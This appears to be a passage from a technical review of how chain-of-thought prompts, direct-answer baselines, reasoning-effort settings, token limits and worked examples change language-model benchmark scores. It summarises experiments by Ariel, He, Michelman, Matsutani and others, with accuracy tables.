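Hou and colleagues also tested updates that replace a value, such as giving someone a new colour. The models scored about 90% on these without written steps. A model can answer such a question by finding the last relevant line, without combining anything. The comparison is loose because the answers are words instead of numbers, but it suggests that models have more difficulty accumulating changes than reading a list of events.

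Unlike swaps of objects, the gains and losses in this task can be added in any order, and adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰. A transformer with suitable weights could therefore answer in a single pass even with a hundred updates. The models fail at that length, which is another case in which they fall well short of the theoretical limit. WMIP is good evidence that written steps help with accumulation, but it does not test the composition of permutations.

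### Switching on reasoning from inside

Chain-of-thought prompts change a model's input text. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same effect by changing the model's internal state. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

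They ran models on 1,000 grade-school maths problems with a direct prompt and with a chain-of-thought prompt, and looked for features whose activity differed most at the first generated token. Then they went back to the direct prompt, which told the model to answer without explanation, and pushed up one or a few of those features at the first token only. They call this steering. On test problems from the same set, GSM8K, accuracy changed as follows, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

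| Model | Direct | Direct with steering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

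For the two Llama models, He and colleagues changed a single feature. The gains were smaller on a logic task about the order of three objects, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50.8% to 61.6%, compared with 77.2% with chain of thought. He and colleagues did not test object tracking.

The feature might have represented only step-like wording, so He and colleagues added a control. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate each problem with words like "First" and "Therefore", but to do no calculation or reasoning before answering. The feature was even less active than under the direct prompt, which is good evidence against the wording explanation. However, they report only the feature's activity for this control, so it does not show how accurate the answers are when a model writes step-like text without working through the problem.

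In a second experiment, which comes closer to that question, He and colleagues suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3 4B while it followed a chain-of-thought prompt. Its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1% even though its responses got slightly longer, so length alone is clearly not enough to keep accuracy high. But suppressing 25 features throughout a response may also damage the model in other ways. Accuracy did not fall on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, but Qwen3 4B was already below chance there, so that result can't rule out general damage.

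### Whether it is the same ability

He et al. conclude that chain-of-thought prompts activate a reasoning mechanism that the model already has. There is a good case for this, because steering doesn't change the model's weights or tell it anything about the problem, yet steering at one token can triple its accuracy. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about the problem either. On this reading, the direct prompt failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

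But the steered models still wrote out their steps. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the most likely first token from an answer-like symbol or number to "Let", a typical start to an explanation. Every model in the table wrote more when steered, and even the 53 tokens that Llama 3.3 70B averaged are enough for a few sums. The feature's activity was unrelated to whether an answer was correct, so He and colleagues describe it as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode. They found a way to make the model start writing, but did not show that it could have solved the problems without doing so.

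On the other reading, the ability includes the written steps, just as the ability of people who can do long multiplication on paper but not in their heads depends on the paper. For a transformer, the steps can be strictly necessary. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then with five objects and enough swaps, some setting of the weights gives the right answer every time with written steps, but no setting does in one pass.

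This second reading fits object tracking better. The model's weights already give it the ability to carry out one swap and the tendency, given the right cue, to write down the result and continue. Following a long series of swaps requires both the weights and the written text. An intervention that raised accuracy without making the responses longer would be stronger evidence for the first reading.

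A direct score and a score with written steps measure two abilities, and an evaluator may need either one. If users will let a model write out its steps, a low direct score is a poor reason to say that it cannot track objects. The score may still accurately measure what the model can do in a single pass, which varies a great deal between models. In Hou and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Falcon3-7B both answered all 60 questions correctly with written steps. Without them, GPT-5.2 got 56 right and Falcon3-7B got 17.

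## What the direct condition measures in models that reason unasked

A direct score shows what a model can do in a single pass only if the model answers without writing out any working first. Many models write out some working even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so their direct scores already include some of the benefit of reasoning. This shrinks the measured gain from chain of thought, which is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy in the direct condition.

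### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

Ariel and colleagues measured the size of this problem by collecting direct answers in two ways. In the **requested baseline**, the prompt asks for only the final answer, but the model can write more. In the **forced baseline**, the software writes the opening of an answer box into the model's reply and lets the model add at most 16 tokens. Starting the reply this way makes the model less likely to run out of tokens before it answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Hou and colleagues' test.

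One question is what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. When the prompt requested only the answer, a Qwen model wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule about reciprocals, and correctly answered 3/2. When the software wrote the opening of the answer box, the same model filled it with 10 × 3/2, which is the result of the division, not the multiplier. With "Let's think step by step", the model wrote 218 tokens and again got 3/2.

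Ariel and colleagues ran the main experiment on 29 open-weight (downloadable) models with up to 35 billion parameters, switching off any built-in reasoning modes. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH-500 (competition maths) and BIG-Bench Hard. After finishing the other analyses, they checked the findings on a fourth test, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They averaged results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates in every condition. They then repeated the experiment with six larger models and with Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship, whose reasoning mode they switched off.

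### How often models reason anyway

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it has more than 16 tokens, and write *w* for a model's share of long answers. The average *w* was 43% on both maths tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, *w* ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

A long answer may just restate the question, so the researchers had another language model check 2,525 requested answers for steps towards a solution. It found such steps in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Multiplying these shares by *w* suggests that models reasoned in just over a quarter of their requested answers on the two maths tests and about one in seven on BIG-Bench Hard.

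When models answered MATH-500 questions at length without being asked to, they were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, they were right 17.7% of the time with forced answers and 46.9% with chain of thought. The unrequested working therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that chain of thought did.

Changing one sentence of the prompt gives better causal evidence because the model and questions stay the same. Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt had no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it included "Do not show any working under any circumstances". Ariel and colleagues also compared four milder wordings. Requested accuracy rose with *w* in all 13 models whose *w* changed by at least 20 points across these wordings. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whatever the wording.

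### Converting one gain into the other

Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. If *C*, *R* and *F* are a model's accuracy with chain of thought, in the requested baseline and in the forced baseline, then

*R* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, so *C* − *R* = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

The gain over the requested baseline equals the gain over the forced baseline times the share of requested answers that are short. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, chain of thought raised accuracy 16.0 points over the forced baseline, and 79% of the requested answers were long. The predicted gain over the requested baseline is therefore 16.0 × 0.21 = 3.4 points, and the measured gain was 2.7 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). Because the model was already reasoning in most of its "direct" answers, an evaluator who asked for direct answers without forcing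 them would have wrongly concluded that it hardly benefits from written reasoning.

The figures above come from 398 questions. A smaller run used 100 questions from each test:

| Qwen4-Max | Long requested answers | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Gain predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

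The formula is less reliable where length is a poor sign of reasoning, as on HotpotQA. Answers there are often long names, and only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Chain of thought also added little, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to change the order of the models. Of the 406 possible pairs of the 29 models, the uncorrected forced gain ordered 84 differently from the requested gain, and the corrected forced gain ordered 88 differently. On MATH-500, the same correction cut the number from 84 to 24.

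### Which models appear to gain most

The choice of baseline can change which models gain more, because *w* varies widely. If every model reasoned unasked equally often, the choice would shrink all the gains by a similar proportion and mostly preserve the ranking. Switching baselines reversed which of two models gained more in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Many of these reversals are between models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500 the order also reversed in 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. Changing the template had less effect. Under the same baseline, 92% to 96% of pairs kept the same order between any two templates.

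Changing the baseline from forced to requested answers reversed the order of two of the larger models' gains on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 70B gained 60.6 points over its forced answers and Mistral Large 3 gained 40.6. Over their requested answers, Llama gained 38.8 and Mistral 40.4. Llama's lead of 20 points became a deficit of 1.6 because it wrote long requested answers to 41% of the questions, while Mistral wrote almost none.

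The choice of baseline also affects whether larger models appear to gain more from zero-shot chain of thought, as Kojima and colleagues reported. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight series of models that differ in size. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one, so neither baseline consistently gives the claim more support.

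Suppose a team can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and will ask the others for the answer alone. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced gains instead of requested gains would lower accuracy by 13 points per chosen model. Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − *w* removes most of this loss on the maths tests, where 50 questions per model are enough to estimate *w*.

### Answer format and solved examples

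The size of the gain also depends on the scoring method. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it is in the required box, while content scoring also counts correct answers in the wrong format. Ariel and colleagues had human raters check 215 answers that counted only under content scoring, and the raters judged 98.1% of them correct.

For one model, Qwen3.5-122B, the scoring rule mattered more than the choice of baseline usually did. When asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, it usually wrote the number without a box. Under strict scoring, its accuracy on these prompts was 11.4% and its gain from chain of thought was 85.4 points. Under content scoring, the figures were 40.2% and 56.8 points. The missing boxes accounted for about 29 points of the apparent gain.

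Ariel and colleagues put five questions with their answers, but no reasoning, before each GSM8K question. These examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points in the forced baseline.

The sign changes because the exemplars also affect how much the models write. After seeing five short answers, models tended to give short answers too, and *w* fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In the requested baseline, the exemplars therefore removed working that had been helping. The forced baseline already left no room for working, so any benefit from seeing solved questions could show up. An evaluator who saw only the 5.67-point drop might conclude that the exemplars confused the models.

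On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of exemplars appeared to add 21.72 points in the requested baseline but only 1.42 with content scoring. Most of the 21.72-point gain came from models learning to put their answers in the box.

### Problems with forced answers

Forcing an answer by having the software begin the model's reply prevents written reasoning, but it can also change the answer in other ways. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B almost never wrote long answers when asked to answer directly, yet it scored 11 points higher when the software began its reply, even with content scoring. Reasoning in the requested condition cannot explain this difference, because it would have raised the requested score instead.

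*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, using maths problems for the open-ended questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its open-ended responses with its thinking mode off. Telling models to give the answer "directly without any reasoning" raised the share of bare answers from almost zero to about 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. For four models, the researchers could also write the start of the reply themselves. When they started it with an open answer box, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8%.

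Some of that 51-point drop comes from the scoring. Lei and colleagues marked only the first boxed answer, even though some models left that box empty or corrected themselves afterwards. Still, the losses were much smaller on multiple-choice questions (18 points) and yes/no questions (9 points), as one would expect if open-ended maths depends most on written steps.

The question format also changes how often models reason unasked. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as yes/no and open-ended questions. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 62.5% of the yes/no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open-ended ones. A "direct" score on an open-ended test may therefore reflect far more reasoning than one on a yes/no test, even with the same model and instructions.

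Training can reduce the leakage. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes a way to train models with both modes that cut the average no-think response on MATH-500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens while keeping accuracy. But a 585-token response still has ample room for intermediate steps, so turning thinking mode off is not enough on its own to ensure that the direct condition measures answers given without reasoning.

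The requested baseline is the right one for someone who will deploy a model with a request for short answers, even if the model writes out its working unasked. The forced baseline comes closer to measuring what a model can do without written steps. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

### Asking a reasoning model to reason

This problem affects a well-known result about chain-of-thought prompts. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per condition. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking". In a third condition they gave no instruction, and many models wrote some reasoning unprompted.

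The five models without built-in reasoning generally did better with the step-by-step prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained 11.7, while GPT-4o-mini's 4.4-point gain was not statistically significant. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. With the step-by-step prompt, responses took 5 to 15 seconds longer (35% to 600%) for the models without built-in reasoning and 10 to 20 seconds longer (20% to 80%) for the reasoning models.

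A higher average could also come with less consistent answers. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right on all 25 attempts. With the step-by-step prompt, this share rose by 10.1 points for Sonnet 3.5 but fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which occasionally missed questions it had always answered correctly without the prompt.

Meincke and colleagues conclude that a step-by-step prompt is rarely worth the extra time for reasoning models. That is good advice about the prompt, but the direct instruction did not switch off these models' built-in reasoning, so they could reason in both conditions. The difference of about 3 points therefore measures the effect of the prompt, not the effect of reasoning itself.

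Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested the effect of the prompt separately from the effect of reasoning. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 past questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, under three prompts. The minimal prompt just asked for the answer. The structured prompt told the model to act as an expert instructor and eliminate the wrong options one by one, and the constrained prompt allowed only a letter in reply.

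| Accuracy on 1,037 questions (%) | Minimal | Structured | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

For the six stronger models, scores under the best and worst prompts differed by at most 0.8 points. Asking for a single letter did not hurt their scores, because the models could reason before answering. A ceiling effect could hide differences between prompts for GPT-5, but probably not for the small DeepSeek model, whose scores were also close together.

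Ku then switched off the thinking phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight models that allowed it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude's from 97.9% to 95.4%. The drops are only a few percentage points, but GPT-5 made almost four times as many errors without thinking and Claude about twice as many. Claude lost 3.9 points on logical reasoning and almost nothing on reading comprehension.

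Even these drops may understate the effect of reasoning. The scores with thinking on match those from the minimal prompt, so the runs with thinking off probably used it too. That prompt doesn't stop a model from working through the options in its visible answer. If the two models did so, the comparison has the same weakness as the requested baseline.

### Reasoning effort and token limits

How much a reasoning model reasons now affects its score more than a sentence asking it to reason. OpenAI lets users set a reasoning effort, which guides how much a model thinks and can range from "none" to "max", depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Terra still offers "none", but the lowest setting for GPT-6.1 Sol is "low". Both default to "medium", so an evaluator who doesn't change the setting is testing the model at medium effort.

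Three experiments from autumn 2026 show what effects this setting can have. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a maths competition, ten times at each setting, and also tested them on GPQA Diamond. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave GPT-5.4 shuffled statements about the order of 4 to 1,024 people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. *CaveBench* (2026) has 200 questions in which a model must work out a sequence of six events from observations, and an answer counts only if the whole sequence is right.

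| Accuracy (%) by effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-5.6-terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| AIME, GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| GPQA, GPT-5.6-terra | 72.6 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Ordering, GPT-5.4 | 77.1 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | – |
| CaveBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 59.5 | 67.0 | 74.0 | – |
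| CaveBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 15.5 | 21.5 | 8.0 | – |

GPT-5.6-terra gained 82 points on AIME between the "none" and "low" reasoning settings, more than the 62 points Gemini 1.0 Ultra gained on object tracking from a step-by-step prompt. Going from "low" to "extra high" added about 7 points. Settings above "low" can matter more on harder tests. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 14.5 points on CaveBench between "low" and "high", while its average output rose from about 520 to 3,330 tokens.

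The "none" column has the same problem as the requested baseline. Sun and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning but allowed up to 128,000 tokens of output, so the models could still write their working in the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher at "none" than at "low", possibly because it wrote out its working. The ranking of these three models also depends on the setting. Claude leads GPT-5.6-sol by 24 points at "none" but trails it by 24 at "low". At "extra high", all three are within 3 points of one another.

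Raising the effort setting can lower a model's score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 13.5 points lower on CaveBench at "high" than at "medium", although its output was only about 10% longer. An evaluator looking for a model's best score therefore has to try several settings.

Setting names are also hard to compare between companies. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, Gemini 4 Neon at "extra high" used 9,852 thinking tokens on average, while GPT-6.1 Sol at "extra high" used 396. Companies count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a test of whether models can identify a word's meaning in a sentence, warns that ranking models at their best settings may mix differences in effort with differences in ability. In that test, the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's score by only 0.6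 points but raised the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's by more than 7.

At high effort, the wording of a question can still affect accuracy even when the instruction around it does not. In a separate test with 2,048 people, Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-5.4 at high effort answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly. When they reshuffled the statements and turned some around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", accuracy fell to 65.0%.

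A token limit can undo the benefit of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues ran eight of the open-weight models in their study with built-in reasoning switched on and a limit of 30,720 tokens, and counted unfinished responses as wrong. Qwen3.5-35B hit the limit on 42% of GSM8K questions and scored 55.3%, compared with 96.3% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Qwen3-14B rarely hit the limit, and its MATH-500 score rose from 87.8% with the step-by-step prompt to 97.5% with built-in reasoning. Across the eight models, cutting the same responses off at 3,072 tokens lowered average MATH-500 accuracy from 85.5% to 51.7%.

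## What worked examples in the prompt add, and when they hurt

Solved questions in the prompt can raise or lower a model's score, because each exemplar can convey several things at once. In the exemplar where Dan, Eve and Finn swap caps, the last sentence, "The answer is white", gives a format for the final answer and indicates that the answer will be one of the colours in the question. The solution also demonstrates writing down who has what after each swap, in about one sentence per swap.

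Comparing scores with and without exemplars doesn't reveal which of these mattered. Each one needs its own experiment:

| What the exemplar may convey | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Count correct answers however the model phrases them, and see how much of the gain remains |
| Set of possible answers | List the options in the prompt without exemplars, or use exemplars with answers picked at random from the options |
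| Procedure | Keep the format and length of the solutions, but replace the reasoning with nonsense |
| Length of reasoning | Keep the questions and answers, but lengthen or shorten the solutions |

### Format, procedure and length

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested the role of format on GSM8K. All their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and adding eight exemplars seemed to help. But the scoring software took the last number in the response, which was not always the boxed answer. When the software scored the boxed answer instead, strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did at least as well without exemplars as with them. This held for seven ways of choosing the exemplars.

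They also blanked out parts of the worked examples but kept the original scoring. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", and fell further when they replaced the solutions too. The remaining phrase, "So the answer is", still helped a little, though it contains no mathematics. When they removed it, accuracy returned to the level with no examples.

Exemplars helped weaker models with more than the format. Llama 3.2 1B and two older 7B models improved clearly with exemplars even under the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the exemplars supplied intermediate steps these models struggled to produce on their own.

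The length of the worked solutions also matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, describes tests of base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Longer solutions in the exemplars generally raised the models' scores on MATH-500. On harder problems, the Yandex team left exemplars out because they can limit how long a model reasons. Exemplars with no reasoning can shorten it even more. The five exemplars in the tests by Ariel and colleagues did this, and whether they appeared to help or hurt depended on the baseline.

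### Fixed, random and similar exemplars

Michelman and colleagues compared four ways of supplying three worked examples. Two used a "frozen" bank of training questions that the model had solved correctly with zero-shot chain of thought. A run could use the same three examples throughout or draw three at random for each question.

The other two used a "learned" bank. The model worked through the training questions with exemplars from the bank in its prompt, and each correct solution joined the bank for later use. The software then picked three exemplars either at random or by how similar their questions were to the current one. With a single greedy agent, the accuracies in percent were:

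| Test | Model | No exemplars | Frozen, fixed | Frozen, random | Learned, random | Learned, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Pro | 47 | 52 | 51 | 12 | 12 |
| FOLIO | Ultra | 49 | 31 | 34 | 26 | 34 |
| Colored objects | Pro | 84 | 84 | 83 | 88 | 83 |
| Colored objects | Ultra | 80 | 11 | 31 | 79 | 44 |
| Object tracking | Pro | 49 | 61 | 60 | 82 | 82 |
| Object tracking | Ultra | 78 | 67 | 77 | 92 | 52 |

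Worked examples raised accuracy in 8 of the 24 comparisons and lowered it in 15. All four kinds helped Pro on object tracking, but none helped Ultra on FOLIO or colored objects.

The largest drop was Ultra's on colored objects, from 80% with no exemplars to 11% with fixed ones. Michelman and colleagues think the fixed exemplars were probably "an unlucky sample", but they did not test this by trying many other sets. Their results suggest that bad luck explains at most part of the drop. In the random condition, Ultra was given a new set from the frozen bank for each of 400 questions in each of six runs, and its accuracy was still only 31%, about 49 points lower than with no exemplars.

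Luck could explain the remaining gap between 31% and 11%. The choice of fixed exemplars, among other things, varied between runs, so the 11% is probably an average over six different sets. Suppose that 30% of possible sets give 80% accuracy and the others give 10%. The average over all sets would be 31%, but about 12% of the time, six randomly chosen sets would all give 10%.

Ultra did far better with random exemplars from the learned bank, scoring 79%. Both banks came from the same training questions, so the difference probably came from the stored solutions. The scoring program may also have failed to read some answers, which would explain part of the collapse, since 11% is below the one in six that guessing would give on a typical item.

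Similar exemplars did worse than random ones from a learned bank in three rows, equally well in two and better in one. Michelman and colleagues suspect that the similar exemplars were too much like one another and that the repetition misled the model, but they did not test this either. Each method also appears to have built its own learned bank, so the comparison may reflect differences in the stored solutions as well as in how each method chose among them.

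There is somewhat more evidence about Pro on FOLIO, where groups of agents scored 1% when given randomly chosen worked examples from a learned bank. Accuracy was also low on the training questions, so the bank probably accumulated few useful solutions.

### Copying from a close match

A model can also go wrong by treating an exemplar as the same problem as the question. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models problems closely matched to each test question, with detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. One exemplar lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The losses on GPQA Diamond were smaller, at 4 to 8 points with three exemplars.

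In one case, the worked example ruled out choosing two neighbours. The test question was about people choosing chairs, and it ruled out only arrangements where someone had a person on both sides. The model applied the stricter rule from the worked example, so it solved the wrong problem.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by letting a model write its reasoning with the exemplar in the prompt, then removing the exemplar before the model answered. Accuracy was higher than when the exemplar stayed in, but lower than when there was no exemplar at all. Some of the harm therefore came from having the exemplar present at the answering stage, and some probably came from its earlier effect on the reasoning.

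Copying could explain Ultra's fall from 92% to 52% on object tracking when similar exemplars replaced random ones. Two puzzles can share every name but differ in one swap, and then a line copied from the exemplar gives the wrong state. But Pro scored 82% with both kinds of exemplar, so similar exemplars don't always lower accuracy.

### Fifteen exemplars for one agent or three each for five

More exemplars can also lower accuracy. Ultra scored 46% on object tracking when Michelman and colleagues put 15 random exemplars from the frozen bank in one agent's prompt, and 88% when they gave five agents three exemplars each and took a vote. They conclude that different perspectives help in a way that extra exemplars in a single prompt do not.

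Most of the 42-point difference, though, comes from overloading the single agent, not from the vote. A single agent with three exemplars from the same bank scored 77%, so going from 3 exemplars to 15 lowered accuracy by 31 points, while going from one agent to five added only 11. Across the six combinations of model and test, moving from 3 to 15 exemplars lowered a single agent's accuracy in four and raised it in two.

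Michelman and colleagues do not explain why the longer prompt hurt. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) offers a possible clue from models that process both images and text. It reports that in three models whose answers stayed well formed, the first exemplar caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in accuracy. Models that produced more malformed answers as the prompt grew declined gradually. Ultra's tracking score hardly changed with three exemplars and fell sharply with fifteen, which looks more like the gradual pattern. Counting Ultra's malformed answers would be a simple way to check.

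### A map that models built but did not use

Examples can also help a model use information it has already worked out from the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this with hidden maps in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. In one version, they assigned 16 fruits to the squares of a four-by-four grid, which the model never saw, and gave it a list of the fruits along a random walk of 48 to 80 squares. Six pairs of fruits then illustrated a move of two squares to the right, and the model had to complete a seventh pair.

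Each example was a complete solved puzzle of the same kind with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy the example's answer. Accuracy improved with examples in nine models from seven families. In a separate test of commercial models, GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples, even with its reasoning effort set to "none" and its output limited to 16 tokens.

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the exemplars helped three Qwen3 models build the map or use it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to identify which fruits were neighbours. The probe worked about equally well with and without exemplars, so the models had built a map either way.

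They then erased the map from the activations and, for comparison, erased a random part of the same size. Erasing the map did more damage than the random erasure, and this difference was larger with 16 exemplars than with none in all 15 combinations of model and grid. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of them. This is good evidence that exemplars made the models rely more on the map.

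But a second set of experiments found that much of the improvement came from a shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the first fruit of the seventh use up 13 of the 16 fruits, so only three possible answers remain. Matsutani and colleagues changed the prompts in four ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the walk in the final question | Accuracy fell only slightly for the Qwen3 models, but clearly for three commercial models |
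| Remove the walks from the exemplars | Accuracy fell substantially |
| Keep the walks but give random answers in the exemplars' pairs | Accuracy fell further |
| Keep only the walks in the exemplars | Accuracy fell furthest |

Shuffling the walk destroys the information about neighbours, so the Qwen3 models must have got much of their improvement by using the exemplars to learn the set of possible answers and ruling out fruits that had already appeared. Elimination can't explain everything, because models that picked one of the three remaining fruits were right more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. The commercial models in particular got better at choosing among the three with more exemplars.

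The probe result means that a model can score low without exemplars even when it has the information needed to answer. Written reasoning might also have brought that information out, but the experiment required immediate answers.

### Hundreds of exemplars

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, put 100, 200 or 300 exemplars in the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They also tried retrieving the five most similar exemplars for each question from pools of the same sizes. Each of the six tasks had 200 test questions, and the prompts asked for answers without explanations. Accuracy in percent was:

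| Task | No exemplars | 100 | 200 | 300 | Five retrieved from 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Navigation | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Fact checking | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
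| Average | 74.5 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

Even hundreds of exemplars added only two or three points on average, and five well-chosen ones did about as well. Similar exemplars made accuracy collapse for Ultra, but not here. Accuracy on the passage questions fell slightly with every kind of exemplar, perhaps because each question already came with the text needed to answer it.

Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but they compared only the best and second-best methods on each task and did not test whether exemplars beat having none. If the two sets of scores were independent, the 3.8-point rise in average score, from 74.5% to 78.3%, would be a little over two standard errors. That is weak evidence of a small benefit, especially since 78.3% is the highest average among nine alternatives to the basic prompt.

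### When a weak baseline makes a method look good

Leaving out exemplars can make a new method seem much more useful than it is. *LogicDiff* (Aman, 2026) changes the order in which LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model, fills in its response. Such a model starts with a fully masked response and can fill in tokens in any order over many steps, usually starting with those it is most confident about. LogicDiff adds a small classifier that predicts each token's role in the argument, and gives priority to premises, then connecting words such as "therefore", then derived values and conclusions.

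| GSM8K prompt | Token limit | Usual order | LogicDiff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 256 | 22.0% | 60.7% | 38.7 points |
| Eight exemplars with reasoning | 512 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.0 points |

LogicDiff nearly triples the model's accuracy when the prompt has no exemplars, but adds nothing when it has eight. An ordinary few-shot prompt with eight exemplars and the usual order scores 9 points higher than LogicDiff without exemplars, so the zero-exemplar result alone would make the method look like a larger advance in reasoning than it is.

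Aman reports both results and suggests that exemplars already lead the model to fill in its reasoning in a sensible order. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the token limit doubled when the prompt changed, and the higher limit could account for some of the baseline's 48-point rise. The shorter limit can't fully explain the baseline's low score, since LogicDiff reached 60.7% under it, but only a run with no exemplars and 512 tokens would separate the two effects.

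## Several attempts or several agents, at equal cost

A weak baseline can also make multi-agent methods look better than they are. Three agents debating for three rounds write nine responses to each question. Comparing their final answer with a single response credits the debate with any gain that nine independent attempts would have achieved without it. A better control uses the same amount of compute for independent attempts and takes a vote among their answers.

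### How agents pass answers on

| Method | What each response builds on | Source of the final answer | Responses in one tested set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | The same prompt every time | Vote | 10 |
| Agents with different exemplars | The question and the agent's own exemplars | Vote | 10 |
| Summarizer | The question; the summarizer also sees all the candidate solutions | Summarizer | 10 + 1 |
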